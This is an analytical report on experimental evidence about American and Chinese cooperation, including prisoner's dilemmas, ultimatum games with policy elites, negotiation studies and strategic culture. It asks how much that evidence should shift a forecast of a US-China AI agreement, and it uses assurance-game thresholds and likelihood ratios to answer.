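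The Chapman and Wuhan students did not make this mistake, since none of their average guesses were far below the true rate. People also don't always rely on national stereotypes, as the Americans in the button experiment expected the same from everyone. So it would be unsafe to assume that Americans and Chinese people always underestimate each other. Their errors seem to depend on the game and on who is playing.

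### Can the same person play both ways?

Comparing players at Chapman and Wuhan cannot separate the effect of culture from other differences between the two places. Some researchers have therefore studied people who belong to both cultures, reminding them of one or the other, a technique called priming. In *Dynamic Influences of Culture on Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2005), Chinese-American participants saw Chinese icons, American icons or plain geometric figures before playing. Those who saw Chinese icons cooperated more with friends than those who saw American icons, but the two groups cooperated equally little with strangers.

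If this is right, part of what people call Chinese cooperativeness applies to established relationships, and experiments with anonymous partners won't measure it. Average results from those experiments would then poorly predict how two people behave after working together for years.

Later studies also found that identity affects behavior. Chen, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Which Hat to Wear?*, reminded students at two American universities of their ethnic identity. Asian students then cooperated more with members of their own group and discriminated more against others. Butler and Fehr (2024), in *The causal effect of cultural identity on cooperation*, studied first- and second-generation Chinese immigrants at an American university and concluded that cultural identity influences cooperation through both preferences and beliefs.

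Priming experiments in psychology have often failed to replicate, and immigrants' children in America may have their own idea of what being Chinese involves. Still, the results give some reason to think of culture more as a set of habits that a situation can bring out than as a fixed level of cooperativeness.

### Are the two countries changing?

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, combined 254 studies of young Chinese adults from 1999 to 2019, with 29,249 participants. They note that China became more urban and individualistic over this period, and its people less trusting, which might reduce cooperation. But people also became more educated and depended more on strangers for their living, which might increase it.

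Cooperation among Chinese players rose from about 44 to 53 percent. In a similar analysis of 511 American studies, cooperation rose from 38 to 46 percent between 1956 and 2017, so the Chinese increase was slightly larger and took a third of the time.

Liu, Spadaro and colleagues, who discuss these trends in a later paper, give the increases as 36 percent in China and 21 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure seems to be a misreading. Yuan and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.018 a year in the log odds of cooperation (the logarithm of the cooperation rate divided by the defection rate). Over 20 years this comes to 0.36, and

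ln(0.53 / 0.47) − ln(0.44 / 0.56) ≈ 0.36.

Going from 44 to 53 percent is a relative increase of only about 20 percent, much the same as the American one.

The Chinese trend is also uncertain. Cooperation started at 44 percent, and the margin of error allows a rise of anywhere from 1 to 17 points. The year of a study explained only about 1 percent of the variation in cooperation between studies, and the rules of the game mattered far more. Cooperation was higher when players could communicate, and the difference was as large as the increase over 35 years of the trend. Cooperation rose along with incomes, city living, internet use and divorce, but all of these were rising steadily in China, so we cannot tell which, if any, was responsible.

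Most people in both countries believe the opposite is happening. In *The belief in a decline in cooperation in the USA and China* (2026), Liu, Spadaro and colleagues asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese people what share of the population would have cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma in various years. They paid a bonus for accurate answers. The table compares some of the guesses with results from single-round prisoner's dilemmas in the Cooperation Databank:

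| Year | Americans guessed | US experiments found | Chinese people guessed | Chinese experiments found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 49% | 57% (6 studies) | 57% | 58% (1 study) |
| 2000 | 45% | 52% (39 studies) | 44% | 63% (1 study) |
| 2010 | 43% | 55% (46 studies) | 45% | 44% (20 studies) |
| 2020 | 40% | 53% (15 studies) | 36% | 41% (10 studies) |

Americans underestimated cooperation in 2020 by nearly 14 points, and Chinese people by fewer than 5. The Chinese respondents thought cooperation had declined more steeply, but they also gave higher estimates of past cooperation. More than 60 percent of people in each country also said that cooperation in general had declined.

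The Chinese experiments in this table do not show the rise that Yuan and colleagues found. The results before 2010 come from single studies, so they are very weak evidence, and cooperation was slightly lower around 2020 than around 2010. One possible reason for the difference is that the rise occurred mainly in public goods games, which produced about two-thirds of the results that Yuan and colleagues pooled. But both sets of Chinese data are limited, so the difference may be due to chance.

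### How large is the difference now?

In the same table, cooperation rates were 11 points higher in American experiments than in Chinese ones around 2010, and 12 points higher around 2020. These comparisons overlap, because each includes studies from up to eight years before or after its date. The gap was similar in the 42-country experiment, run in 2018. Americans passed on 48 percent of their money, the second-highest figure of any country, and Chinese participants passed on 36 percent, the third-lowest. The Americans in that experiment were on average 12 years older than the Chinese participants, and more of them were women, which may account for some of the gap.

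The Chapman and Wuhan experiment used students and real money, the 42-country experiment used online panels and mostly hypothetical money, and the databank combines many separate studies. The gap is between 9 and 12 points in all three, which is fairly reassuring given how different they are. But they all concern the prisoner's dilemma with strangers, and the gap may not carry over to other games. In the public goods game, for example, students in Boston contributed only slightly more than students in Chengdu before punishment became possible.

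The gap may also be temporary. If the trends Yuan and colleagues estimated for both countries continued, Chinese cooperation would catch up in about 30 years, but the Chinese trend is so uncertain that this is little more than a guess. Attitudes can change much faster. Among Wuhan students who played compatriots, the average rating of the United States fell from 2.9 to 2.4 in the 15 months between the two waves.

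Nationality is a weak predictor of what any one player will do. Suppose we pair a random Chapman student with a random Wuhan student, and each cooperates at their group's overall rate. They will make the same choice in about half of pairs. Only the American will cooperate in 30 percent of pairs, and only the Chinese student in 21 percent.

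## Do results from students and citizens carry over to leaders and states?

Experienced officials turn down unfair offers much as students do, at least in the United States. National differences in cooperation carry over less well to behaviour outside the laboratory, and when researchers tested them against the COVID-19 pandemic, these differences predicted almost nothing. It is hard to find cases where culture explains a state's behaviour but the state's power and interests don't.

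Suppose students in one country cooperate less than students in another. We can infer that the first country's government will also cooperate less only if the difference holds among officials, who differ from students in several ways. Officials have been through a long selection process and have years of experience. They bargain over far more than $10, meet the same counterparts repeatedly, answer to a public or a party, and rarely decide alone. There is some evidence on each of these factors, but not on all of them together.

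### Officials in the ultimatum game

LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014), in *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, recruited 102 Americans with an average of 21 years' experience in diplomacy or policy strategy. Sixty-seven had held senior government positions, including in Congress, the State Department and the Treasury, and most of the others were corporate strategists. The recruits played the ultimatum game with each other, and 132 college students played it separately. Players could win the $100 prize in a lottery at the end of the study. Each person made an offer and stated the smallest offer they would accept.

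| | Students | Policy and business elites |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer | $39 | $43 |
| Average minimum demand | $25 | $31 |

The elites both offered and demanded more. Typical offers differ by up to about ten percentage points between students in different industrialised countries, and a career in policy seems to make about half that much difference. Bargaining would not necessarily fail more often among elites, because their higher offers nearly offset their higher demands.

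LeVeck and colleagues found that patience and strategic reasoning, the obvious traits that might explain the elites' higher demands, point toward lower demands instead. They measured patience by asking people to choose between $100 in 30 days and a larger sum in 60 days. They measured strategic reasoning with games won by the player whose guess is closest to, for example, two-thirds of the average guess. A player who thinks the others will guess at random, averaging 50, should guess 33, and one who expects the others to work that out should guess 22.

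The elites were more patient than the students and reasoned more strategically, but people with either trait tended to demand less. The elites' extra patience should have lowered their average demand by about $2, but they demanded $6 more than the students on average.

Experience is a better explanation, since the elites with longer careers both offered and demanded more. Age does not seem to explain this, because older people did not demand noticeably more in a separate sample of 1,007 people from an online labour market. The experiment does not show whether officials learn to insist on a fair share or whether those who insist on one have longer careers.

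It also doesn't show how officials bargain for their country. A hundred dollars is a small sum to a former member of Congress, who can afford to refuse a low offer on principle. LeVeck and colleagues found no sign that richer participants demanded more, though their measure of income was crude. They connect their result to climate diplomacy, in which poorer countries have rejected terms they considered unfair even though almost any agreement would have left them better off. This is plausible, but climate talks differ from the ultimatum game because a country that rejects a deal can expect another round and may get better terms. Even selfish countries would therefore sometimes refuse unequal terms.

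The same laboratory studied a choice closer to treaty-making. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) asked 95 American policy elites about joining an international trade agreement. They varied whether the United States had a 50 percent chance of breaking the agreement later, and whether the agreement included formal penalties. The elites were less willing to join when the United States might break the agreement, with or without penalties. The more patient elites were especially reluctant, perhaps because they gave more weight to their country's reputation.

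Governments do make promises they are unlikely to keep. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States signed without a politically workable plan for the emission cuts it required. Individual officials may dislike false promises and still serve in a government that makes them.

### How different are elites from the public?

Experiments on ordinary citizens are more useful if officials respond to situations much as other people in their country do. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer gathered studies that had run the same experiment on both groups, for example by giving some participants an extra piece of information and measuring how it changed their decisions. He compared 162 such effects between the groups. Elites and ordinary people differed significantly in 39 of them, and in only 19, or 12 percent, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

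Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, reproduced this result but found a problem with its interpretation. A treatment that influences neither elites nor the public will show no difference between them, which isn't evidence that the two groups respond alike. Only 30 of the treatments they considered had a clear effect on elites, and only 28 had one on the public. Among the 30 that influenced elites, the two groups differed significantly in 19, or 63 percent.

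The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Selecting treatments that clearly influenced elites favors those where chance exaggerated the effect on them, which makes the gap look larger than it is. The exact percentage is also uncertain because it is based on only 30 cases.

The evidence on opinions is firmer. Kertzer also compared answers to 1,504 matched foreign policy questions from 5,741 American foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the public, surveyed between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic characteristics. This suggests that much of the gap comes from demographic differences between elites and the public, and less from being an official. Bram reached a similar conclusion from five experiments on domestic politics, in which American local politicians,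 state legislators and members of the public were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power.

These studies compare elites with the public, and the elites in both bargaining experiments were American. To make a forecast about an agreement between Washington and Beijing, we need to compare American elites with Chinese ones. If people everywhere move closer to offering and demanding an equal split as they gain experience, as Americans seem to, officials from two countries should differ less than students from those countries do. But officials may instead learn the customs of their own ministry, in which case they could differ more. Chinese officials would have to play the same games for us to find out.

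### Higher stakes and repeated dealings

*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011) reports an experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in villages in north-east India, with prizes from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest prize was worth many months' work. Responders rejected unfair offers far less often as the prize grew, and rejected hardly any at the top level. So a responder who refuses $2 out of $10 would probably accept $200,000 out of $1 million.

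Leaders may reject an unequal treaty even when the stakes are enormous. The villagers who turned down money lost it themselves, whereas a leader who rejects a valuable agreement personally loses very little and may gain from looking tough. The leader's decision may therefore be more like a $10 game than a 20,000-rupee one.

Repetition changes the game itself. Consider the prisoner's dilemma that students at Chapman and Wuhan played, in which mutual cooperation earned 8 tokens each, mutual defection earned 4, and defecting against a cooperator earned 12. Now suppose that after every round there is a probability *d* that the same two players meet again, and that each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. A player who always cooperates can expect to earn 8 / (1 − *d*) in total. One who defects at once earns 12 and then 4 in every later round, or 12 + 4*d* / (1 − *d*).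 Cooperating pays at least as well if

8 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 12 + 4*d* / (1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5.

If the players are more likely than not to meet again, even a selfish player should cooperate with someone following this strategy, but should still defect against someone who always defects. The repeated game is therefore an assurance game, in which a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette's review of experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), found that people cooperate more when future rounds are more likely, though many still defect when cooperation could earn them more.

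The single-round gap of about 9 points between American and Chinese students is therefore a weak guide to how the two governments would treat each other over decades. The gap could shrink because long-term self-interest gives both sides the same reason to cooperate, or grow if one side expects less from the other and so never starts cooperating. The calculation assumes that each side notices when the other defects, which is easy in a game with tokens but much harder when AI development is secret.

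### Answering to the public

Leaders may set their own views aside if voters or colleagues would punish them for an agreement. In that case, it matters what the public wants from the other side and what leaders think the public wants.

In *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024) ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States to see how a possible shift of power affects support for freer trade between the two countries. They argue that citizens of a rising power should favour cooperation more, because their country will have more say over the rules. The results supported this, with China as the rising power and the United States as the declining one. The study appeared online in January 2026, but the surveys are older, since the team had already described the results in October 2022. The earlier version, *Power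 Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (2022), links the tension over trade to people's growing concern about unequal gains.

This is the reverse of the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where Americans were more cooperative. The results don't really contradict each other, because one study measured views on trade policy and the others measured willingness to give tokens to a stranger. But they do show that a national cooperation rate is a poor guide to support for a particular agreement. Under this explanation, Chinese support for cooperation could also fall if people there came to see China as the declining power. However, the comparison includes only one rising and one declining power, so some of the difference between the two publics could have other causes, including culture.

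Related research suggests that people pay attention to what the other country does as well as which country it is. In *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade*, stories about broken promises made people see a trading partner as less trustworthy, generally regardless of which country it was. *Relative gains in the shadow of a trade war* found that people care whether their own country gains more than its partner, but that this matters less when the partner would lose from the deal. This held whether the partner was China or an unnamed country. Both results fit the idea that people apply ordinary notions of fairness to rivals.

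Even when leaders want to follow public opinion, they may misjudge it. Kertzer et al. (2026) analysed surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites, taken between 2004 and 2024, and found that these elites overestimated how isolationist the public was. A paired experiment found that elites also underestimated how much an international organisation's endorsement would sway the public. These errors came from stereotypes about the public more than from elites assuming that the public shared their views. An American negotiator might therefore give up on a deal that voters would have accepted. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, so public opinion must reach them in other ways, and these surveys of Americans don't show how accurately they read it.

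### Deciding as a group

Governments mostly decide through cabinets, committees and ministries. In principle, this could magnify a small difference between populations. Suppose each country picks seven people at random and cooperates if at least four of them vote to. If individuals cooperate at the overall rates from Chapman and Wuhan, the results are:

| | One person cooperates | A committee of seven cooperates |
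|---|---|---|
| Americans | 56% | 63% |
| Chinese | 47% | 43% |

A gap of 9 percentage points between individuals grows to about 20 points between committees. This gap grows with committee size, for the same reason that two pools, each filled by a thousand people, differ more reliably than two individuals do.

The members of real committees, however, are not a random sample, they persuade each other, and some of them outrank the others. Discussion also seems to make groups more selfish. In *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (1998), Gary Bornstein and Ilan Yaniv found that groups of three playing against other groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. Tim Wildschut and colleagues pooled many prisoner's dilemma experiments in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) and found that groups were also considerably more competitive towards each other than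 individuals were.

So deciding as a group seems to have the opposite effect from experience, at least on players' willingness to accept poor offers. A delegation of veteran diplomats is both experienced and a group, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger. The difference between acting alone and acting as a group could easily be larger than the difference between nationalities.

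### A failed prediction

If cooperation games measure something general about a society, they should predict how its people behave when strangers depend on them. The pandemic seemed a good test. Staying at home was a burden on the individual but protected others, so many social scientists described it as a public goods problem.

*Cooperation and Trust Across Societies During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Romano, Spadaro and colleagues, 2021) used a survey of 34,526 people in 41 societies from March to May 2020. Respondents reported how willing they were to make sacrifices, whether they were isolating and washing their hands, how often they had gone out in the past week, and whether they supported measures such as mandatory quarantine. The researchers registered their hypotheses before obtaining the data. The main one was that people would do more for others in societies with more cooperation and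 trust. They measured cooperation using the results of the 42-country prisoner's dilemma that several of them had run in 2018.

Differences between societies accounted for 8 to 15 percent of the variation in responses, depending on the question, which is similar to their share in the games. But neither a society's cooperation rate nor its level of trust predicted any of the responses or how strict its government's rules were.

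Some results contradicted the theory. People reported staying at home less in countries with a stronger rule of law, and more where infectious disease had historically been common. Both patterns are the reverse of those in the climate game.

The survey relied on volunteers who passed it on to others, and 68 percent of respondents were women, so its samples were far from representative. The researchers repeated the analysis with representative samples from 24 countries and with a separate survey of 112,136 people. They still found no consistent link, with one partial exception: people did somewhat more in societies where players of the prisoner's dilemma had expected more cooperation. That evidence was weak, but it fits with other signs that expectations matter more than general willingness to cooperate.

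The failure has several possible explanations. Romano and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed at home to protect themselves and their families, in which case it was not much of a sacrifice for strangers. People in different countries also had different information about the virus. I think the test had two other limits. It relied on self-reports, and people who live among careful neighbours may rate themselves more harshly. It also included only the 29 societies with data on both cooperation and the pandemic, so it could have missed a modest link.

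The measure of cooperation may also have been the wrong one. Andre and colleagues report that cooperation rates in their 125-country climate game correlate with vaccination and blood donation. Countries with higher rates also tend to collect more tax and be more peaceful. These outcomes are closer to what we want to know about states than anything a student experiment measures. But richer countries have higher cooperation rates in the game, and they also have more vaccines, better blood banks and more effective tax offices. The correlations show that the game measures something real, but not that cooperativeness causes the better outcomes.

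Cooperation can also change faster than culture does. Mellacher (2020), in *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19*, had four successive economics courses at an Austrian university play a public goods game. Between 67 and 76 percent of students contributed in the year before the pandemic, and 71 percent did just after the first lockdown began. By October 2020, only 43 percent did. The students were different each time, and the drop was only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, but it was more than twice the usual gap between American and Chinese players. A cooperation rate measured in 2018 may have been out of date once the pandemic came.

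### When negotiators come from different cultures

Most cooperation games give players two options and no chance to talk. Negotiators can exchange information, and their main difficulty is often finding a deal that suits both sides. Negotiation researchers measure how well they do this by joint gains, the total value of an agreement to both parties.

Two governments might negotiate over inspections and access to computer chips. The first values getting everything it wants on inspections at 80 points and on chips at 20, and the second values them the other way round. Splitting both issues evenly gives each government 50 points, but each gets 80 if it gets its way on the issue it cares about more. They have to learn each other's priorities to find the better deal, and each may be afraid to reveal its own.

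*Inter- and Intracultural Negotiation* (Brett and Okumura, 1998) compared American, Japanese and mixed pairs in this kind of exercise. The mixed pairs reached lower joint gains and understood each other's priorities less well. Both Americans and Japanese did better among themselves, so the problem was their different ways of exchanging information, not poor negotiating by either group. Americans tended to ask and answer questions directly, while Japanese negotiators tended to infer priorities from the pattern of offers.

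People can adapt, however. In *Negotiation Behavior When Cultures Collide* (2001), Adair, Okumura and Brett analysed what negotiators said to each other. Japanese negotiators communicated indirectly with other Japanese but more directly with Americans, while the Americans changed much less. If this is typical, the side with more experience of the other's habits does most of the adjusting, and mixed pairs should do better when at least one side has that experience.

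Leigh Anne Liu and colleagues studied American and Chinese negotiators in *The Dynamics of Consensus Building in Intracultural and Intercultural Negotiations* (2012). Pairs from the same country were more likely than mixed pairs to reach a shared understanding of what they were negotiating about, but the gap depended on who was negotiating. A strong desire for quick, definite answers hindered mixed pairs more, while concern for face, or how others see one, helped them more.

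This research carries over to diplomacy better than the games with strangers do, because it studies people from two cultures bargaining with each other. It probably still overstates how hard it is for governments to bargain across cultures. Governments have interpreters, country specialists and months to work out what the other side wants, while participants in an experiment usually have an hour or two. Diplomats also share a professional culture. But the participants had no reason to see each other as enemies. An American official who suspects a Chinese official of bluffing may learn less from a direct answer than a manager in a classroom would.

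### Do states have strategic cultures?

Some scholars look for culture in the conduct of states rather than individuals. They study strategic culture, a country's lasting beliefs about war and rivalry, such as how common conflict is and whether force works. Leaders absorb these beliefs from their country's history and texts. The best-known study of China's strategic culture is Alastair Iain Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (1995).

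Johnston tested the popular belief that Confucian tradition makes Chinese rulers prefer harmony, defence and diplomacy to force. He analysed the Seven Military Classics, the standard texts of Chinese military education, and the advice that officials of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) gave on dealing with the Mongols. He found two sets of ideas. The Confucian ideas appeared mainly in the language officials used to justify policy. The ideas that guided decisions were that conflict is normal, that the enemy is a permanent threat, and that attacking is preferable when one is strong enough to win. The Ming did attack more when they were stronger, and turned to defence and accommodation when they were weaker.

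Realists explain the conduct of states by their power and the threats around them, so they see no need for a cultural explanation of this pattern. Any state with a dangerous neighbour might attack when strong and make concessions when weak. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Yuan-kang Wang concludes that the balance of power explains the choices of the Song and Ming dynasties better than Confucian ideas do.

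Johnston anticipated the objection and argues that the hard-headed outlook was itself a culture, which officials learned from texts and kept even as the threats facing China changed. If so, a state with a different tradition could have responded differently to the same neighbour. But the two theories mostly predict the same decisions in the Ming case, so those decisions can't show which theory is right.

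To separate them, we would need cases where they predict different behavior. We could compare states in similar positions but with different traditions, though no two states are in quite the same position. We could also follow one state whose position changes quickly. Its conduct should change with its power if realists are right and lag behind if culture matters, but a lag could also mean that leaders were slow to notice the change. Colin Gray, another scholar of strategic culture, objected that the attempt is misguided because culture is part of how a state behaves and cannot be isolated as a separate cause. He may be right, but if every action counts as an expression of culture, we cannot use culture to predict what a state will do.

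Although they are on opposite sides of the debate, neither Johnston nor Wang found that Confucian ideas restrained Chinese rulers who were strong enough to use force. Forecasters should therefore not count on a cultural preference for harmony to keep Beijing to an AI agreement.

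## How much should cultural evidence change a forecast about an AI agreement?

Evidence about culture should move a forecast of an AI agreement between the United States and China by about five percentage points, though the direction is unclear. Someone who starts at 30 percent might reasonably end up at 26 or 35. More weight should go to what the two governments do next and how well each can detect cheating by the other. These figures are judgements, since nobody seems to have tested whether results from cooperation games predict treaties.

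### What is the forecast about?

An "AI agreement" could be a promise to hold talks or a treaty with inspectors, and the chances of each are very different. The examples below use the question of whether, by the end of 2028, the United States and China will have a written agreement in force that requires both to limit or disclose something specific about advanced AI and gives each a way to check on the other.

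Signing an agreement and complying with it need separate forecasts. If the chance of signing is 30 percent, and the chance that both sides then comply for five years is 60 percent, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent. Ideas about fair division probably matter more for signing, and habits of retaliation more for compliance.

### What have the two governments agreed?

Nothing the United States and China have announced so far would count. Their officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no procedure for checking this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Unpacking President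 Trump's Visit to China* (CSIS, 2026) described that summit as likely to be the first of four between them that year.

In September the Chinese and US governments made AI part of their regular trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi visited Washington shortly afterwards. On the last day of the visit, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. That night the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel through which each government could alert the other to AI incidents. Both are for communication and don't oblige anyone to build or use AI differently. ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the resulting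 working groups.

The American and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026". The Chinese text did not use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", although the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported.

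The two sides also described the agenda differently. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese commentary account, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested defining and grading risks, settling which incidents each side must report and how quickly, setting consequences for failing to report, and bringing in more countries. Bessent also mentioned the channel for reporting incidents, so both sides want to hear about serious accidents. But a week after his speech, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain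 Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI that is broader but vaguer than the 2024 statement. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, he first said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major operation should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for human control of AI in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism.

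### Did the November dialogue take place?

There is no public sign that the US-China AI talks expected in November took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. A week later, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, treated the Shenzhen summit as the next exchange, or let the date slip. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural time to announce a new date.

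### Is a global agreement more likely?

A global AI agreement is probably out of reach as long as the United States opposes one. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI. His administration had already declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, though China signed it. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2025, and a year later Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can bind a government.

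Interests explain this contrast at least as well as the idea that individualistic Americans resist rules and collectivist Chinese welcome them. The United States, as the country ahead in AI, has the most to lose from common limits, and China can expect more support in a forum where developing countries have most of the votes. The American position has also changed much faster than American culture. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China's backing.

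### How confident does each side need to be?

Suppose that restraint in AI is an assurance game, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. Each government has four possible payoffs:

- *R* if both cooperate
- *T* if it defects while the other cooperates
- *P* if both defect
- *S* if it cooperates while the other defects

If a government thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it can expect *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* from cooperating and *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P* from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

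*p*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

The left side is what a government gains by cooperating with a cooperator, and the right side is what it loses by being cheated, each weighted by how likely it is. Solving for *p* gives the lowest level of confidence at which cooperating makes sense:

p\* = (*P* − *S*) / [(*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*)]

With *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0, p\* is 2 / (1 + 2), so a government has to be two-thirds confident that the other will cooperate. If it can detect cheating early and catch up before falling far behind, being cheated does it less harm. If *S* rises to 1 as a result, p\* falls to 1 / (1 + 1), or one-half.

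The formula works only if *R* is greater than *T*. Otherwise the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence makes cooperation worthwhile in a single round.

Other changes matter too. The numbers are invented, as before:

| Situation | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Early detection of cheating | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
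| Early detection, but inspections expose secrets | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Terms that one side finds unfair | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| Greater fear of a race between both | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| More to gain from racing alone | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 0 | 91% |

In the third row, inspections make the agreement less valuable because each side has to reveal things it would rather keep secret. Losing half a point is enough to cancel the whole benefit of detection. EconoTimes reported a suggestion by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and this result is a reason to take it seriously.

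### Where does culture come in?

Culture could affect how likely a government thinks the other is to cooperate. The experiments suggest that this effect is modest. Students at Chapman and Wuhan guessed about the same cooperation rate for both countries. In the red-button experiment, the Chinese students' expectations of Americans and of their compatriots differed by 12 points. A shift of 10 points is therefore a fairly generous allowance for culture. Here is what it would do in the starting case, compared with early detection:

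| A government's confidence in the other | With no change | With 10 points more confidence | With early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| 55% | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| 60% | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 70% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

So a cultural difference in trust matters only if confidence is already close to the threshold. The same is true of detection, though detection varies over a wider range in this example. With other payoffs, the 10-point cultural difference could matter more than detection, so the table doesn't show that verification is more important than culture.

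A better argument is that verification affects both governments. If Beijing can detect American cheating early, it needs less confidence that Washington will cooperate before it cooperates itself. Washington then has more reason to expect cooperation from Beijing. The two governments can also build a verification system, whereas they can't choose their cultures. But this depends on the system working. If a government can train a dangerous model in a data centre that nobody knows about, *S* stays at 0 and the threshold stays at two-thirds.

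Culture could also affect how much a government values a deal. In the 60-country study of fairness, most people in China opposed redistributing gains that came from luck, while Westerners more often thought such gains unfair. Governments with these different views might disagree about what a country with a lucky early lead should give up, and one might find the terms humiliating. If that lowered its *R* by half a point, the confidence it needs would rise from 67 to 80 percent. But this is inferred from how people divided bonuses between workers, and nobody knows how much it applies to governments.

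The leaders' political positions probably affect these values more than culture does. According to Berkowitz, Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race. If he thinks winning alone is worth as much as mutual restraint, *T* equals *R* and he would need to be certain that China would cooperate. A president from the same culture who was more afraid of losing control of AI could need much less certainty.

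### A worked forecast

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one outcome over another. Suppose that 30 of 100 pairs of rival states in a situation like this one reach an agreement. Of those 30 pairs, 12 have a cultural gap like the one between the United States and China, as do 35 of the other 70. The gap is present in 40 percent of the pairs that agree and 50 percent of those that don't, so the likelihood ratio is 40 / 50 = 0.8. Of the 47 pairs with the gap, 12 reach an agreement, so taking the gap into account lowers the forecast from 30 percent to about 26 percent.

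The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 30 percent chance is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.429. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 0.8 gives odds of 0.343, which convert back to a probability of 0.343 / 1.343, again about 26 percent. A ratio of 1.25 gives about 35 percent.

Some evidence suggests a ratio below 1. Chinese students cooperated less than Americans in recent prisoner's dilemmas and struck Americans more often than each other, and mixed pairs of negotiators sometimes miss the best deal. Other evidence suggests a ratio above 1. Chinese students' choices were more closely tied to what they expected from their partners, so reassurance might work well, and students in both Boston and Chengdu mostly punished free-riders. A forecaster who found both sets equally convincing would multiply by 0.8 and then by 1.25, which cancel out, and would stay at 30 percent.

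The results depend on the starting forecast as well as on the ratio:

| Forecast before the evidence | Ratio of 0.8 | Ratio of 1.25 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 6% | 14% |
| 30% | 26% | 35% | 56% |
| 70% | 65% | 74% | 88% |

### Why not a larger ratio?

The Chapman and Wuhan experiment gives a rough idea of how large an adjustment is reasonable. The chance that a randomly chosen player cooperated is about 51 percent. Learning that the player was from Wuhan multiplies the odds of cooperation by 0.84, and learning they were from Chapman multiplies them by 1.19. So if we use ratios of 0.8 and 1.25, we are already assuming that culture tells us slightly more about a treaty between two governments than nationality tells us about a student's choice in the experiment.

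That is generous, because the evidence gets weaker at each step from students to officials, from officials to governments, and from a choice about tokens to a treaty. Researchers found no consistent link between national cooperation rates and behaviour in the pandemic.

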